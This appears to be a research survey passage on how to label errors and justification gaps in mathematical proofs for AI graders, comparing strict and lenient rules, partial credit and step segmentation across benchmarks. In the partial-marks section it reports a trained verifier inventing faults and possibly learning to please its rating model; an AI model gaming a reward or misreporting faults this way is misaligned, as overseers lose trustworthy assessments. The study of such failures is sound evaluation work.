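| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | Incorrect | The conclusion rests on two properties that the solution never proves |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | Probably an error | Whether the annotator thinks the missing justification is necessary |
| PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues | Great or Bad | Whether the labeler needs pencil and paper to check it |
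| Physics study, Yeadon and colleagues | No error | The claim is plausible, and nothing in it is false |
| Olympiad verifier, Huang and Yang | Justification gap | The argument is incomplete, so the verifier assumes convergence and checks step 2 |
| Module checker, Barkallah and colleagues | Acceptable elision, with the verdict "INCORRECT" | An expert finds the claim obvious |
| Calibrator, Barkallah and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | Whether the omission is routine or leaves a key claim unjustified |
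| Error proposer, Nie and colleagues | Not flagged | A competent reader can fill the gap by standard methods |
| Putnam100 policy, Nie and colleagues | Minor | The problem asks for the limit and doesn't explicitly ask whether the sequence increases |
| Hard2Verify policy, Nie and colleagues | Minor or substantial | Whether a two-line argument counts as routine |
| FirstProof-Eval policy, Nie and colleagues | Minor | The step names a valid route to convergence |

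The uncertain entries come from words like "necessary" and "routine", which describe how a reader relates to the text.

### Why the answer depends on the reader

The rule "a competent reader can fill the gap" is incomplete unless it specifies the reader. A lecturer may supply the two missing lines without noticing they are missing, but a student who was introduced to limits last week may be unable to supply them, and for that student the missing lines are the point of the exercise.

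The projects assume different readers. Barkallah and colleagues appeal to an expert, and Nie and colleagues to a competent reader using standard methods. A grading prompt tested by Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* is at the other extreme. It tells the model to act as a strict grader who "pretends not to know much math" and won't fill in gaps. That grader would reject step 1 if it regarded the two claims as nontrivial.

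The purpose of the text matters too. If the same sequence appeared in a long research paper, few referees would ask for a proof that it increases. But a student who omits that proof in an exercise on convergence has skipped most of the exercise. The Putnam100 policy partly accounts for this, because it does not excuse omitting something the problem explicitly asks for. That clause doesn't cover Step 1, which omits facts that are central to the problem but that the problem never mentions.

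In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes several kinds of gap. An enthymematic gap occurs when the author has the whole argument in mind but leaves part of it off the page. An untraversed gap occurs when the author has never checked directly that each claim follows from earlier ones by basic inferences. An inferential gap occurs when the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. Fallis argues that mathematicians knowingly leave untraversed gaps and that their colleagues accept this.

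A grader can't see these differences, because Step 1 would read the same whether the writer worked out both lines, recognized a familiar type of problem, or followed a mistaken argument that happened to give a true claim.

For *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), Line Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers. She concludes that their refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach publication. This is a reason for caution in applying journal standards to language model output. The author and referee of a published proof could both have tried to fill a gap in it, but an annotator may be the first person able to do so for a gap in a model's solution.

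Experts also expect different amounts of detail on research problems. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research to test AI systems. Barkallah and colleagues built a benchmark from the referee reports on the project's second set of problems. One error they list is that a proof about matroids asserts a reversal of certain relations "without calculation or argument". Nie and colleagues drew FirstProof-Eval from the same project, but under their policy a lack of support alone doesn't show that the route fails, so the same assertion could be a minor gap in their benchmark.

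### The case for strict rules

The main argument for strictness is that a grader can miss a false claim when its proof is omitted. If the first term of the example is changed from 1 to 3 and step 1 stays the same, the sequence begins 3, 2.236, 2.058, so it is decreasing and stays above 2. Both unproved claims are then false, although the sequence still converges to 2. A grader who accepts "increasing and bounded above" because the phrase usually fits such problems would miss this, while one who insists on the two lines would find the mistake at once.

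Nie and colleagues found a more serious case when they re-examined Hard2Verify. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into finitely many smaller ones, with sides parallel to the original and no three sharing a corner. An ant moves by choosing a small rectangle and walking from one of its corners to an adjacent corner. The task is to prove that an ant that gets from the bottom-left corner of the large rectangle to the top-right must choose some small rectangle at least twice.

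The model's solution first claimed that every cut runs all the way across, so the pieces form parallel strips. It argued that where a vertical cut ends, the rectangle above or below must also have a corner, so three rectangles would share a corner. This argument is plausible but false. A counterexample is a 2 × 2 square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is divided into two unit squares. The vertical cut ends at the center, which is a corner of both unit squares but only the midpoint of the top rectangle's lower side. No three rectangles share a corner, and the pieces are not parallel strips.

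The rest of the proof used the strips to count the ant's moves, so it failed, and Nie and colleagues judged that no local repair would fix it. The original annotators had marked every step correct. Hard2Verify recorded 42 solutions as fully correct. Nie and colleagues reclassified five of them (12%) as incorrect, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Four of the five contained a false step. The fifth left out one direction of the proof, which takes a full page in the official solution.

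Human reviewers missed these errors in three rounds of review under one of the strictest rules in use. A strict rule helps only if the grader notices that something needs proof. That is harder to notice when a claim comes with a partial reason, like the one about corners, than when it comes with none.

A gap can also occur where a proof refers to an earlier result. In a proof that Barkallah and colleagues examined, an early proposition shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this proposition as if it showed that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Their checker found the gap because the rewritten module placed the proposition's exact statement next to the lemma that used it.

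Skilled readers tend to make a different mistake by repairing the proof themselves. Naik and colleagues describe a model that was given a proof with an incomplete case analysis, invented the missing argument, and then accepted the proof. They found this behavior in all the models they studied. One of their remedies was a prompt that tells the model to try to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed specific changes. If the grading rule forgives any gap a competent reader can fill, the grader has to notice when they are filling one and check that the added argument works.

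Strictness does less harm when the solver can respond. Huang and Yang encourage the solving model to revise its text even when it disagrees with a complaint, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. A false alarm about step 1 would add two lines to the proof. The solver can't respond to an annotator's label in a dataset, so a true step marked wrong for its brevity keeps that label.

### The case for lenient rules

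Every informal proof leaves something out. Proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a program checks every inference, omit the least, but Barkallah and colleagues note that formalizing research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. A rule that counted every omission as an error would therefore reject nearly all ordinary mathematics. Pandit and colleagues avoid this by requiring only "sufficient" justification, but labelers must then judge what is sufficient, which a strict rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

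Nie and colleagues have a practical reason for leniency. In a search for solutions to open problems, most candidates are wrong and a valid one is precious, so they tell their judging model that wrongly rejecting a solution is worse than missing an error. They also work out how much reading this leaves for human experts. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, r the share of invalid candidates that the checker rejects, and f the share of valid candidates that it wrongly rejects. For each valid solution that survives, an expert has to read this many candidates on average:

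1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are valid. A lenient checker that rejects 70% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones leaves experts about 333 to read. Of these, 47 or 48 are valid, so the experts read about 7 candidates for each valid one. A strict checker that rejects 90% of the invalid ones and 37% of the valid ones leaves about 127, of which 31 or 32 are valid, so they read about 4 for each valid one. The strict checker saves the experts about 206 readings but loses about 16 more valid solutions. Which checker is better depends on whether expert time or valid solutions are scarcer. Nie and colleagues prioritize valid solutions by capping f and then making r as large as possible.

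### What strictness does to false alarms and missed errors

Naik and colleagues measured the trade-off on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. They tested six models with three grading prompts, one with minimal instructions, one with a rubric, and a strictest one that required step-by-step evaluation. Under the strictest prompt, most models missed almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and on flawed proofs, dropped by as much as 27.3%, for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

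The prompts also differed in format, so this isn't a clean test of how to treat gaps. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may overlook the larger structure of a proof, which can resolve an apparent local problem. They add that catching nearly every flawed proof is weak evidence of skill, since a model that rejects almost everything would do the same.

To examine this, they had a coding agent write 12 prompts for finding errors and tried them on one open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. In the prompt called Extreme Skeptic, the model starts from the assumption that the proof is wrong and accepts no unjustified claim, however obvious. It missed few flawed proofs on the full benchmark. On a smaller set of 140 flawed proofs, however, it identified the actual error in only 108. (Another model had annotated those errors, and the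 researchers inspected 15 of the annotations.)

Comparing two of the other prompts is more relevant to the question about step 1. Under Strict Grader, the model looks for unjustified claims as well as logical errors. Under False Lemma Verifier, it looks for stated lemmas that are false by trying simple counterexamples. The same model, reading the same proofs, gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 51% of the problems. With False Lemma Verifier, it raised very few false alarms but missed many errors. Some of the disagreement must have causes other than the treatment of unjustified claims, because under False Lemma Verifier the model ignores anything that the proof doesn't present as a lemma, claim or fact.

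For their final checker, Naik and colleagues combined 12 judgments and accepted a proof if at least eight were favorable. Several of the new prompts allow gaps that a reader could trivially fill. With GPT-OSS-120B, this checker rejected 14% of correct proofs and accepted 14% of flawed ones. The benchmark scored proofs from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as correct. When they also counted proofs with a score of 6 as correct, which had lost a point for something minor, the results shifted for most models.

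Nie and colleagues held false alarms down and compared how many flawed solutions each method could still reject. The table gives their results for GPT-OSS-120B when a method may reject at most 5% of valid solutions. (Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for accepting a flawed proof and Nie and colleagues use it for rejecting a valid one, so their published rates are easy to confuse.)

| Share of flawed solutions rejected | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
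|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any of 16 judgments is unfavorable | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Reject above the best threshold of unfavorable judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Propose errors, then judge how serious each one is | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The zeros mean the method could not stay within the 5% limit. If one doubt in 16 readings is enough to reject a proof, too many valid proofs fail. Asking separately whether an objection is real and whether it matters works much better.

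Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for this table on the same solutions they tested, which favors the threshold-based methods. In a fairer test on Putnam problems, they set the threshold beforehand on separate solutions, and their method rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

With a different model, GPT-5 mini, rejecting a solution on a single doubt worked well on Hard2Verify, where it caught 82.9% of flawed solutions within the same limit. It still failed on the other two benchmarks. The results may differ because the valid solutions in Hard2Verify had already passed a strict rule about justification, while official Putnam solutions and research proofs can be terse, which gives a strict reader more to object to. But Hard2Verify has only 37 valid solutions by the revised count, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

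Barkallah and colleagues also found that filtering complaints by severity helps. On Hard2Verify, removing the calibrator and passing on the module checker's complaints directly worsened the balance between finding wrong steps and avoiding false alarms. As expected, repeating the whole check and keeping every complaint caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

Huang and Yang report no figures for their verifier because they weren't trying to benchmark it. After long use, they say it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes reports gaps that are only slightly beyond trivial and that mathematicians wouldn't regard as gaps. Their impression matches the measurements in that false alarms often concern what a proof omits.

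None of these experiments changes only the rule for gaps while keeping the proofs and the grading method the same. Nie and colleagues come closest to having the materials for such a comparison, since they wrote three policies and used one procedure, but they applied only one policy to each benchmark. How much the rule affects the grading of a step like the one about the increasing sequence is therefore still unmeasured.

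## How should a partly correct step, or one with several inferences, be labeled?

Under the usual rule, a step is wrong if any inference in it is false. This works if a grader only needs to know whether later steps can rely on this one, but neither this label nor partial credit records which part failed. Labeling the parts separately or splitting the step keeps that information, but each extra judgment is another chance to reject a sound inference.

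### One false inference makes the step wrong

Suppose a step contains k inferences, and each fails independently with probability e. All of them hold with probability (1 − e)^k, so the step is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k

The table gives the results when each inference has a 3% chance of failing.

| Inferences in the step | Chance that the step is wrong | Sound inferences in a wrong step, on average |
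|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 5 | 14% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 26% | 8.9 |

A grader labels a ten-inference step positive only if all ten inferences hold, so a single failure makes the label negative. On these figures, exactly one inference failed in 87% of the steps labeled negative, so most of the inferences in a long step marked wrong are sound.

A single label can hide how much of a step is correct. The only error in the cosine step from ProcessBench is a missing minus sign in one identity. The negative label is right, but the step would get the same label if it were entirely wrong.

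The rule is still reasonable when other steps build on this one, since a reader who relies on a step needs all of its claims to hold. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) use a similar standard for facts in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Their annotators could call a factual step "fully attributable" to a source only if the source supported all the information in it. The rule also saves work on bad steps, because a grader can stop at the first false inference, though they still have to check everything in a step before passing it.

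### When failures come together

Real inferences don't fail independently. If a step contains ten inferences that each fail 3% of the time, the chance that the step is wrong ranges from 3%, if they always fail together, to 30%, if no two ever fail together. It would be 26% if they failed independently.

Shared causes lower the figure, because a model that misreads the problem may get every inference in a step wrong at once. Differences in difficulty between steps also lower it. Suppose inferences never fail in half of the steps and fail 6% of the time in the other half. The average failure rate is still 3%, but only 23% of ten-inference steps are wrong.

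Inferences also depend on each other. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls an error carried forward an "accumulation error", and this can happen within a single step too. In the cosine step, the substitution and the simplification are valid given the false identity. A grader who judges each inference by itself counts one error, while a grader who also requires true premises counts three. Both mark the step wrong, so they won't notice that they disagree unless they label each inference separately.

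REVEAL, a dataset from Jacovi and colleagues, allows a rough check of the formula on steps within an answer instead of inferences within a step. It has 1,002 model-written answers containing 1,979 factual steps, or about two per answer. Annotators found full support for 43.8% of those steps. If every answer had exactly two factual steps, and steps lacked full support independently of each other, 1 − 0.438², or 81%, of answers would contain a step without full support. The actual figure was 77.3%. Some clustering of unsupported steps in the same answers would explain the difference, but so would the variation in the number of factual steps per answer.

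### Partial marks

A partly correct step could instead get partial credit. Most of the evidence on partial credit comes from people and models that grade whole proofs.

A three-level scale was used by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, to train a verifier, a model that criticizes and scores proofs. Experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic was sound but it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had fatal errors or critical gaps. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score s′ came to the expert score s:

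reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

At first, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned the full reward even if it had invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques, and trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted scores no more accurately than before. Because the same model helped set the reward, the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that this model rates highly. Even so, a grader can evidently get the score right without having found the fault.

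A step label of 0.5 also doesn't distinguish an error from a justification gap, because the middle score covers both small falsehoods and omitted details.

Olympiad graders use a finer scale, from 0 to 7. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts mark 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Each problem had its own marking scheme, drafted by a language model, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme awards points for four parts:

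- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case.
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position.
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients.
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct.

Two proofs can both score 5 out of 7 but fail in different places. One that earns 1, 2, 0 and 2 has a gap in the middle of the argument, while one that earns 1, 2, 2 and 0 is missing its final lemma. The four separate marks show which part to repair, which the total can't, and the grader has already worked them out before adding them up.

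The total score also doesn't show how many inferences failed, because one early mistake can lose more points than two late ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that would lose a chosen number of points. They penalized faults in fundamental parts more heavily, because a gap there typically loses points under several criteria.

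Finer scales also give graders more room to differ. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 flawed solutions from Ospanov and colleagues, and came within one point of each other on 85%. Ma and colleagues report 87.5% agreement within one point on the proofs that more than one expert marked. The experts in both studies had marking schemes, but an annotator asked to give a single step a mark out of seven would usually have nothing comparable.

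Partial marks are more useful for ranking. Ma and colleagues used several evaluators to choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The proofs their fine-grained evaluator chose averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a yes-or-no evaluator. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. If none of the 16 proofs is fully correct, a yes-or-no evaluation gives little basis for choosing among them. The finer scale may not account for the whole improvement, though, because the fine-grained evaluator also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it combined several runs. With OpenAI's o3 as the grader, removing the reference and the scheme raised the average error from 0.96 to 1.68 points and made the grades about 0.9 points too high.

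*RefGrader* (2025) also reports that models give too much credit to weak proofs, especially those that deserve between 0 and 3 points. It notes that unfinished arguments are hard to grade because the credit they deserve depends on whether the approach could work, and a grader who can solve the problem only by a different method may not know. The same difficulty arises when a single step starts a promising calculation but makes a mistake halfway through.

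Fractional labels cause a problem for process reward models, whose step scores are usually probabilities. If annotators label half-right steps 0.5, a score of 0.5 could mean that the step is very likely half right, or that it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, also makes no sense if the scores represent partial credit.

A simple remedy is to record the fault next to the score. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) requires a mark from 0 to 7, an explanation of how the points add up, and a separate list of specific errors. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) has no partial marks. Its judges label each proof correct or incorrect, justify the label in writing, and can comment on individual sentences. They flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.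 A yes-or-no label with a comment on the faulty sentence is probably more useful for finding out what went wrong than a score of 5 out of 7 alone.

### Separate labels for parts of a step

Some steps have parts that are easy to name in advance. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a model answers questions by calling tools such as a search engine or a weather database. Each step has a thought (the reason for the next call), an action (the tool's name) and an action input (what the model sends to the tool). Annotators labeled each part correct or incorrect. Suppose a model needs last year's rainfall, rightly decides to look up past weather, picks the right tool and enters the wrong year. Annotators would label only the action input incorrect.

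The annotators also rewrote each incorrect part, and the model continued from the corrected version, so the mistake didn't carry into later steps. The rewrite also records partial correctness well, because it shows how much had to change. For the lopsided subtraction described earlier, a rewrite would also subtract 12x from the other side. Labeling parts couldn't record this as exactly, because the subtraction is a single operation with no natural parts.

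The cost is three judgments per step instead of one, plus the writing. The labels also mix truth with usefulness, because Nath and colleagues define a correct step as a reasonable action toward the final answer. And more detailed labels don't necessarily make better training data: reward models trained on labels for parts picked the right answer 49.48% of the time, against 60.25% for whole-step labels. (GPT-4o, not a person, had written the training labels.)

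REVEAL's annotators first decided whether a step was relevant, and whether it stated a fact that needed an outside source, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both. They then checked facts against Wikipedia passages and inferences against the earlier steps. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an answer that says Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows logically from the two figures.

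When a step contained both a fact and an inference, Jacovi and colleagues had annotators assume the inference was right while checking the fact, and vice versa. This keeps one error from producing two negative labels. The team ran the two checks as separate tasks, often with different annotators, because they thought that reading a source closely and following an argument interfere with each other.

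Asking separate questions helped models judge whole answers. Google's PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it judged an answer in one go and 76.4 when it checked each step for relevance, factual accuracy and logic and the results were combined. (These are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.) Part of the gain probably came from the rule for combining results, which rejects an answer if any check fails, because about 80% of the answers were incorrect.

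Annotators found the separate questions hard. Agreement among five annotators was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 18% of answers had at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label, and Jacovi and colleagues moved those answers to a separate set. About 24% of the disputed factual steps involved problems with the label definitions, and one of the labels was "partially attributable". A middle label for each part can bring back the vagueness that separate labels were meant to remove.

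REVEAL also provides little evidence about steps that combine a fact with an inference, since only about 1% of its steps do. Separating facts from logic doesn't help label a step that contains two facts. Jacovi and colleagues re-examined 40 steps that annotators had labeled unsupported and found one that made two claims, only one of which the evidence supported. They note that sentences combining several facts would need an additional method to extract the individual claims.

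### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues keep one label per step but add a list of the earlier steps on which it depends. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, and from which nothing can be removed without making the step unverifiable. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A model reads the solution and lists the premises of each step.
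2. A model checks each step for mathematical errors by itself, and for logical consistency with its premises alone.
3. A program follows the links between steps and finds those that are valid but rest on a wrong premise.

A step can then be labeled correct, a native error (the mistake is in the step itself) or an accumulation error (the step relies on an earlier mistake). In the solution about 20!, the factorization of 20! would still be labeled correct, and the later step that relies on the false line would be labeled an accumulation error.

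The table shows how often two models correctly labeled steps in solutions that reached a wrong answer to a grade-school problem. Each model was given either all the earlier steps or only the premises it had identified.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
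| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Most of the improvement is on accumulation errors, partly because the procedure is designed to find them by following links, while a model that sees the whole solution has to recognize them unaided. However, both models also rejected more correct steps, which can outweigh the improvement for a weak model. On solutions to competition problems that reached the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, and it did worse overall than when it saw every earlier step.

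Missing a premise is more harmful than listing an extra one, because a valid step can look unsupported without all its premises. The stronger models found roughly 90% or more of the premises, and giving them the correct premises made little difference to their overall accuracy. However, these figures depend on reference labels written by another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When the researchers inspected 71 samples, they disagreed with five of its error labels and four of its premise lists.

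Listing a step's premises shows which earlier steps it depends on, but not which inferences within those steps. Suppose step 3 concludes that n is even, which is true, and that n is greater than 10, which is false. Step 4 uses only the fact that n is even. Because step 4 is linked to step 3 as a whole, and step 3 is wrong, step 4 is labeled an accumulation error even though it used nothing false. Step 3 has to be split before step 4 can be labeled correctly.

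### Splitting a step when it can't be checked whole

An agent that splits steps as needed comes from Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. The agent is a language model that works through a proof over many rounds and keeps a file on each step. Every step is in one of three states:

- Open: the agent hasn't yet managed to verify the step. All steps start here.
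- Verified: the agent has written the step out in detail, the detailed version holds, and every outside result it uses has a proof or a precise source.
- Flawed: the agent can point to a specific false statement, invalid inference, contradiction or misapplied theorem.

In each round, the agent takes the most important open step and tries to expand it. The expansion has to reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so the agent can't make a bad step pass by substituting a different proof. The agent also sorts what the step uses into statements from the proof, significant outside results, and routine background. For example, the standard proof that √2 is irrational includes the step "a² is even, so a is even." The statements from the proof are that a is an integer and that a² is even, and the outside result is that any integer with an even square is even.

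If a step is too coarse or contains several nontrivial inferences, the agent replaces it with smaller steps. Each new step starts as open and gets its own check. Every mathematical sentence in the original has to appear word for word in at least one file, which keeps the agent from losing part of the argument when it splits a step.

Before rejecting a proof, the agent reconsiders any step it has marked as flawed. If the objection concerns only wording or an unstated convention, the agent marks the step open again. The agent accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it goes five rounds in a row without verifying another step or splitting one. The states of the steps show whether the agent rejected a proof because of an error or because it got stuck.

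Sun describes how an agent split one step of a topology proof into three. The original step had the form "A = B and B = C, so A = C", and the agent gave each equality its own step and used a third to combine them. It could then see that several later steps had stayed open because the two equalities lacked support. It briefly marked the combined claim as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict it, but withdrew the objection after finding that the theorem concerned a different construction. Once it had found support for both equalities, it verified the remaining steps in turn.

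A single label on the original step couldn't have shown that two separate justifications were missing. But the agent verified the proof in this run only after Sun supplied an unstated assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. It had failed in all three of its test runs on the same proof.

The test used 21 proofs of research problems from the First Proof project, 11 valid and 10 invalid. A checker succeeded on an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods built on the same generation of OpenAI models, and averaged the results over three runs.

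| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent rejected every invalid proof but failed to verify three valid ones. The sentence-by-sentence method also made three mistakes, failing to accept two valid proofs and accepting one invalid one. Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to accept an invalid proof or to reject a valid one.

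The comparison between those two methods doesn't test splitting, because the prompts for the sentence-by-sentence method also told the model to split coarse steps and used the same three states. That method lacked the detailed record of premises and outside results. Better evidence for splitting is that Codex 5.4 did better sentence by sentence than on whole proofs, both valid and invalid, although the prompts differed in other ways too.

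Ten proofs are too few to establish a low error rate. A checker that misses 26% of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but Sun chose these proofs deliberately. Sun, the only author, also designed the agent and ran the test.

The proofs were also public, so the models might have seen discussions of them. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof. Sun also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a single prompt, to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and it judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material on the internet, which would make the benchmark a poor test for any recent model. Otherwise, Gemini did better with one prompt than the models did with the whole procedure.

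### What splitting costs

Splitting a step into inferences gives the grader more decisions to make, and under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrongly rejected inference is enough to reject the whole step. If a grader wrongly rejects each valid inference independently with probability f, they wrongly reject a valid step with k inferences with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 2%, they would reject 18% of valid ten-inference steps. To reduce that to 5%, they could wrongly reject only about one valid inference in 200.

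Small inferences should be easier to judge, so f should fall as steps get smaller, but only testing can show whether it falls far enough. It may have in Sun's test, since the two methods that read whole proofs rejected about as many valid proofs as the agent did. The agent also rechecks suspected flaws, which helps because both checks must be wrong to produce a false alarm.

Smaller pieces also lose context. One factual step in REVEAL referred to a basketball player only as "Brown", and the search for evidence returned irrelevant passages because it needed his full name, Jaylen Brown. In proofs, the missing context can be an assumption that holds only in one part of the argument. Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of an invalid proof, and it withheld approval nine times. It justified this by calling a step flawed for contradicting something established earlier, but the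 step belonged to a proof by contradiction, where reaching a contradiction is the goal. The agent was right to withhold approval, but for a bad reason. Shao and colleagues had to train their verifier out of a similar habit of inventing faults.

The three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify all relied on unstated conventions. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive in such problems, although the stated conditions allow them to be zero. The third assumed that a certain kind of group can be represented by matrices. A reader of the whole proof might not notice these assumptions, but an agent that has to list everything a step uses will, and it then has to decide whether the omission matters. Sun calls these rejections "pedantic hyper-rigor". The severity classes discussed earlier could help by letting the agent record a minor gap instead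 of leaving the step open.

Graders can make fewer judgments by splitting only the steps they have already rejected. If 100 steps have five inferences each, and 3% of inferences fail, about 14 steps are wrong. A grader who catches them all makes about 170 judgments, 100 on whole steps and 70 on parts, compared with 500 if they split every step. Splitting the rejected steps recovers the information that the negative labels leave out, but it can't uncover errors in the steps that the grader passed. Sun's agent also examines the steps that look fine, because it has to write out every step in detail before accepting it. This adds work on every step of the proof.

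## How does the size of steps change where an error appears to be?

When steps are larger, the first error falls in a lower-numbered step, and that step's negative label covers more correct inferences. The error is also easier to locate because there are fewer steps to choose from. The size of these effects in real data is unknown, since there seems to be no experiment in which people marked the first error in the same solutions divided into steps in two different ways. Even when everyone agrees on the step boundaries, a mistake can occur several steps before it becomes visible, and graders then have to decide which step to mark.

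### One mistake, three step numbers

Suppose a solution contains twelve inferences and only the eighth is false. Each step could contain one, two or four inferences. A grader reads each version and stops at the first wrong step.

| | Twelve steps | Six steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Step 8 | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| Inferences with a positive label | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Valid inferences under the negative label | 0 | 1 | 3 |
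| Chance that a blind guess names the right step | 1 in 12 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |

(The last row assumes the guesser knows there is an error somewhere.)

Someone who wants to repair the solution learns less from the coarser labels. With twelve steps, the label identifies the false inference, but with three it only narrows the search to inferences 5 to 8. The grader had to check 5, 6 and 7 before reaching the mistake, but the label doesn't show that they passed. Coarse steps can also hide a disagreement, since graders who blame inference 7 and graders who blame inference 8 mark the same step in two of the three versions.

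Step numbers can change even when the steps stay the same size. If the model starts by restating the problem on its own line, every later number goes up by one, and the mistake in the twelve-step version moves to step 9. This makes statistics about error positions hard to compare across datasets. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of errors come early, in steps 1 to 4 for the two easier groups of problems and steps 2 to 6 for the two harder ones. Cutting every step in half would roughly double those step numbers without changing the mathematics.

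### How solutions get cut

*TRACES* (2026), a study of how to stop models from reasoning longer than necessary, says there is no agreed definition of a step. It lists four ways to divide a text: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at markers or points of uncertainty as the model writes, and by asking a model to divide it. Dividing by paragraph is the most common, which in practice means splitting at every blank line.

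Blank lines are there for layout, though they are easy to find. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that they can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. Some models use single line breaks instead, so a whole argument can end up as one step. *Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps a displayed equation attached to the sentence that follows it, unless the equation ends with a full stop.

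Other projects use particular words to find where steps begin. *ATTNPO* (2026) splits long reasoning at phrases that often begin a new step, such as "First" and "Therefore". These phrases usually mark a split only after a blank line, but "Wait" does so anywhere, because it often introduces redundant checking that the researchers want to penalize separately. They then merge very short pieces with their neighbors.

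Keeping a solution's numbered steps may be simpler, since the writer has already chosen the boundaries, but one step can then contain several inferences. *AbductionBench* (2026) prompts a model to keep any numbering, bullets or similar markers when it segments a text, and never to split or merge numbered items. The model is to use one "inferential move" per step only when the text has no such markers. Four inferences written under "Step 2" therefore stay in one step, but would become four steps if the solution had no numbering.

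At Meta, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, trained models to mark their own steps as they write. They first had a larger model divide existing solutions so that each step served a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer, and then trained smaller models on the result. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 with blank lines to 6.0 for one model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for another, with similar accuracy and length. (These averages come from separately generated solutions, because the training changed the models.)

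Xiong and colleagues also print one passage cut both ways. A model is working out the size of a fraction involving a complex number z = x + yi. With blank lines, the passage runs from step 9 to at least step 13:

- Step 9 announces that the second term comes next.
- Step 10 writes out the fraction.
- Step 11 expands the numerator, correctly.
- Step 12 simplifies the denominator, z − i + 2.
- Step 13 introduces the formula for the size.

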